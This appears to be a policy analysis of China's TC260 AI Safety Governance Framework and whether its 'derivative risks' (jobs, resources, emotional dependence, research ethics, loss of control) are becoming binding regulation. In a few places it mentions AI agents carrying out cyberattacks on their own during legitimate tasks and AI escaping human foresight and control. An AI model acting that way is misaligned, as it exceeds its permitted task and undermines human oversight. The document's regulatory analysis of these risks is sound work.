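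The entry on self-directed cyberattacks brings back the problem version 1.0 had with its ethical risks. TC260 defines application risks in version 3.0 by misuse, abuse and malicious use, but an agent can carry out a cyberattack on its own during a legitimate task, without anyone misusing it. A regulator who relied on the definition would look for a careless or hostile user and might not find one.

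TC260 also writes about extreme outcomes more directly than it did in 2024. Version 1.0's principle of inclusiveness and prudence called for timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development. Its general statement of principles also calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks, which the 2024 statement did not mention. In version 2.0, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a sudden leap in intelligence. In the preface to version 3.0, it writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress as models learn to improve themselves, and that people should watch whether the pace and direction of development move beyond what they can foresee and control. Two years after version 1.0, the concern that Hong emphasises has spread well beyond the derivative class.

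The most visible addition in version 3.0 is its material on agents. Wen explains the separate entries for agents and embodied AI by saying that people used to bring their real-world activities and information online, whereas what an agent does online can now have direct physical effects. In the Chinese text, the section on derivative risks starts on page 12 and the next chapter on page 14, while a new appendix on managing the risks of agents runs to about nine pages.

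## Whether the class leads to binding rules

By late 2026, the documents that explicitly build on the framework were still drafts or voluntary guidance. China had binding rules on some of the same risks, but they were based on other laws. On this evidence, the framework could be read as a roadmap for future rules, a statement of concern, or diplomacy.

### Roadmap, statement of concern or diplomacy

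Sheehan and Singer see Framework 2.0 as a roadmap, and expect China to turn it into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would act on comparable guidance. They cite the precedent of version 1.0, which TC260 followed four months later with a draft system of AI standards to implement it. According to SESEC, that draft identified standards for the inherent risks and for all four types of application risk, which then included ethical risks.

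Some of the planned standards, those on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. TC260's later practice guide, the draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), refers to the labelling standard as mandatory, so the committee's work can lead to binding rules. However, labelling is a form of online content control, which Chinese regulators already knew how to enforce. It is therefore weaker evidence that they will act as quickly on jobs or water.

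Wen Yuheng argues that the framework can influence companies even without legal force. He told CCTV News that regulators can use version 3.0 as a standard when supervising companies, and that customers will trust companies more if they follow it voluntarily. This works for duties a company can carry out, such as keeping logs, but less well for most derivative risks, because an inspector can't, for example, hold one company to a standard for national unemployment.

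The case that the class will remain only a statement of concern starts with China's priorities. Sheehan and Singer do not expect content control to stop being the main driver of binding AI rules. They also judge that China gives development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice, and hopes standards and model evaluations will make burdensome regulation unnecessary.

The "AI Plus" policy supports this view. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025, a month before Framework 2.0, to spread AI through the economy and society. Most derivative risks are side effects of that spread, so strict limits on them would work against the policy. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), by the legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, points out that "AI Plus" calls for faster development of companion applications, the products most likely to make users emotionally dependent.

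Like the official English translation, parts of the text suggest a diplomatic purpose. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage in version 2.0 that describes version 1.0 as meant to "promote consensus and coordinated efforts" among governments. Other passages call for countries to share information about AI threats. Sheehan and Singer still read the framework as mainly for domestic use, because of the domestic standards and the domestic setting of the release. They think it offers other governments an example but does not prepare any particular agreement.

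Events in July 2026 fit that conclusion. According to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest of technology news, China signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization and published an action plan on AI cooperation. It therefore had more suitable diplomatic tools than a technical document. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a Xinhua commentary on Xi Jinping's speech at the Shanghai conference, did use the framework's vocabulary when it warned of "inherent and derivative risks" (内生和衍生风险), but its examples of technology ethics, data security and regulatory systems barely overlap with TC260's derivative class.

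### Risk grading and its standard

Framework 2.0 grades risk by three factors: where people use an application, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. It has five risk levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The drafters want regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather general and "a bit bureaucratic". Ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard.

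TC260 published a draft of that standard on 15 July 2026. China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, describes a two-step method. Developers and operators first classify an application by its setting, capabilities and task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling equipment. They then grade it by how likely harm is and how severe it would be. If an application's risks fall on different levels, the highest level applies.

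The standard is not yet final, according to both available accounts. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, both give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments. China Briefing calls the comment period unusually long. The year may be an error, since 13 September 2026 would have been exactly 60 days after publication. If so, the comment period is already over.

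Even a final version would probably be a recommended standard. But China Briefing notes that regulators often use such standards to judge whether companies comply with binding laws, and that state-owned companies may require bidders to meet them. Companies could therefore find the standard hard to avoid long before any law requires it.

The scale is hard to apply to derivative risks because it grades one application at a time. Suppose 2,000 companies each buy a different scheduling assistant and leave ten posts unfilled as a result. Each assistant might deserve a low grade, even though together they have removed 20,000 jobs. The rule of applying the highest level does not solve this, because it compares the risks within one application and does not add up effects across many.

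The draft may even have weakened the link to scale. China Briefing lists the draft's three dimensions of classification as setting, task and capability, where Framework 2.0 had scale of use instead of task. Scale could still affect classification through the severity of harm. The likelihood of harm is also hard to establish. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2026), a state research institute, writes that the probability of AI displacing workers is hard to calculate.

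Grading suits companion chatbots better than it suits effects on jobs or electricity, because a chatbot's provider can count its users and the harm probably grows with their number. For jobs or electricity, a ministry would have to track totals across a whole sector. TC260 is recruiting drafters for separate documents on finance, healthcare and broadcasting. Sector regulators could use these for such tracking, but the documents cover the security of applications.

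The practice guide that TC260 released for comment in January 2026 is the clearest documented link between the derivative class and a working procedure. Under the guide, an organisation planning an AI application should first consider the application's effects on ethics, the economy and society, and decide whether it is necessary and reasonable. The organisation should then identify inherent, application and derivative risks, and a note refers it to Framework 2.0 for the method. It then grades the application on a five-level scale. Every party that builds or runs the application needs a safety capability at least as high as that grade.

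This procedure gives a company a reason to ask about social effects before it buys a system. But the guide's later tests cover matters such as harmful output, machine collisions and the reliability of important decisions. None measures lost jobs or water use. A company could write "possible job losses" in its plan and continue as before. The guide is also voluntary, and the January text is a draft.

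### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence is the derivative risk with the most detailed binding rules. The Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, issued on 10 April 2026, have been in force since 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of speaking and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Five bodies issued them jointly, namely the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation.

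Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the main duties:

- Providers may not design a service to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction. They also may not encourage dependence by pandering to users.
- They must tell users that they are talking to an AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without trying to prolong the conversation.
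- They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14.
- They must submit a safety assessment before launch, and another when they reach one million registered or 100,000 monthly active users.

If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, the authorities can order it to stop the service and fine it up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. These fines are small for a large company, so the power to stop a service is probably the greater deterrent.

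A reporter for the overseas edition of People's Daily tried several companion platforms for *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) and found that EVE, MoMood and others now require users to verify their identity. Some also lock minors out between 22:00 and 6:00. These changes show that providers are responding, but not that fewer users have become dependent. Yao Rong, an education scholar at East China Normal University, told the paper that pop-up reminders do not prove a provider has met its duties. He thinks regulators should also examine whether the product's design draws users into longer conversations.

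The measures do not cite the framework as part of their legal basis. In the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), Article 1 names the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the regulations protecting minors online. The CAC's December 2025 draft listed more laws and regulations, but also not the framework. Latham & Watkins' summary of the individual articles does not mention the framework either.

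That omission does not rule out influence, since a regulation takes its authority from laws and not from a technical document. The CAC guided Framework 2.0, which warned of emotional dependence, and published its draft rules three months later. But the CAC could have been responding to concerns raised by events abroad, without drawing on the framework. *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”* (Zhang Ying, 2026) points to suicides among American teenagers after intense involvement with chatbots, and to a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into seven chatbot companies in September 2025. The available evidence does not show that the framework led to the measures, though they address the same subject.

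The measures may also miss much of the dependence that comes from wide use. They exclude services such as question answering, work assistants and education, provided these involve no continuing emotional interaction. Zhang objects that people can also become dependent on general chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese pupils, cited by People's Daily, over 60 per cent had used AI and nearly half turned to it when something troubled them. These figures suggest that rules for one type of product cannot cover all emotional reliance on AI, though they do not include how many pupils used companion apps.

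The binding rules on human-like AI interaction services still give prominence to content control and development. Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) lists the prohibited activities, starting with content that threatens national security or the socialist system. Inducing dependence comes fifth. The rules also encourage companies to expand into childcare and companionship for older people. China can evidently promote an industry while imposing binding rules on it, which is evidence against the view that development policy leaves derivative risks to voluntary guidance.

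### Research ethics

Research ethics also has formal rules, but Framework 2.0 probably did not prompt them. CAICT records that MIIT and other departments published a draft on managing AI ethics in August 2025, a month before the framework came out. Ten departments later issued the trial measures on AI ethics review. Latham & Watkins date the joint issue to 20 March 2026, while the law firm Han Kun (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, says the measures were published and took effect on 2 April.

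Organisations whose AI work may raise ethical problems must set up ethics committees and review that work. Some high-risk projects that affect human behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review. These requirements put one of the framework's policy responses into law, but they do not cover people who work outside institutions.

TC260, the committee behind the framework, published its own *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* in May 2026. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), the guidelines cover development, services and use, and are a "principle-based and reference technical document". They do not themselves create legal duties.

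### Employment, resources and learning

These risks lie mostly outside the authority of the CAC and TC260. The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security is responsible for employment policy, and the Ministry of Education for schools. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration plan the electricity supply, while other ministries manage land and water. A binding rule would normally have to come from these bodies or from the State Council.

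The State Council's guidance on employment-friendly AI addresses job displacement, a risk that Framework 2.0 also covers, but the guidance's known tasks are ordinary labour policy and do not depend on a cybersecurity document. CAICT argues that industry cannot manage this risk on its own, so a TC260 standard for developers would probably be the wrong instrument.

The practice guide shows that TC260 has turned little of its concern about these risks into instructions. The Ministry of Education's information centre and two large state banks helped to draft the guide, yet it contains no check for weaker learning and no limit on electricity or water use. Ministries may regulate data centres or classroom AI under their own powers. Such a rule would count as a result of the framework only if it cited the framework, adopted its grading or had a drafting history that connected the two. For these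 three risks, the most convincing view is that the framework is a statement of concern.

### Loss of control and the wider law

China is moving towards binding rules on loss of control by regulating AI agents. In July 2026 its standards administration approved work on a mandatory national standard for the security of agent applications, according to the digest *网信产业动态周报*. The CAC is in charge of the standard, and the state-owned operator China Mobile leads the drafting. The digest does not connect the standard to the framework, though version 3.0 gives agents much more attention than version 2.0 did. A standard for agents can require developers to limit an agent's permissions or provide a reliable way to stop it, but it would not prevent the slow loss of control that occurs when institutions delegate too many decisions to AI.

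General legislation has so far done less to address derivative risks. Xinhua reports that the amended Cybersecurity Law now covers AI. According to China Briefing, it also raises penalties for violations involving data handling, prohibited content and transfers of data abroad. These are long-standing concerns of the CAC, and the penalties do not apply to a company that replaces its staff with a lawful, well-secured AI system.

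A comprehensive AI law could go further. China dropped such a law from its 2025 legislative agenda in favour of pilots, standards and targeted rules, but on 31 July 2026 an NDRC spokesman said the government would speed up work on it. He spoke of balancing development and security, and of immediate and long-term concerns. Those aims would allow the law to cover employment or resources, but do not commit the drafters to including either.

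The CAC's own list of priorities is mixed evidence on whether this class of risks will lead to binding rules. 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that the CAC official Wang Lihong named five challenges on 1 September 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 appeared. They were technical weaknesses, extreme loss of control as models gain new abilities, the rapid spread of agents, misuse, and "technological hegemony", by which Wang meant measures such as other countries' export controls.

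The list included research ethics in genetics and falling demand for traditional labour, both in wording close to Framework 2.0's. But Wang did not mention electricity, water or emotional dependence, and placed job losses under misuse, although they can occur when companies use AI as "AI Plus" encourages.
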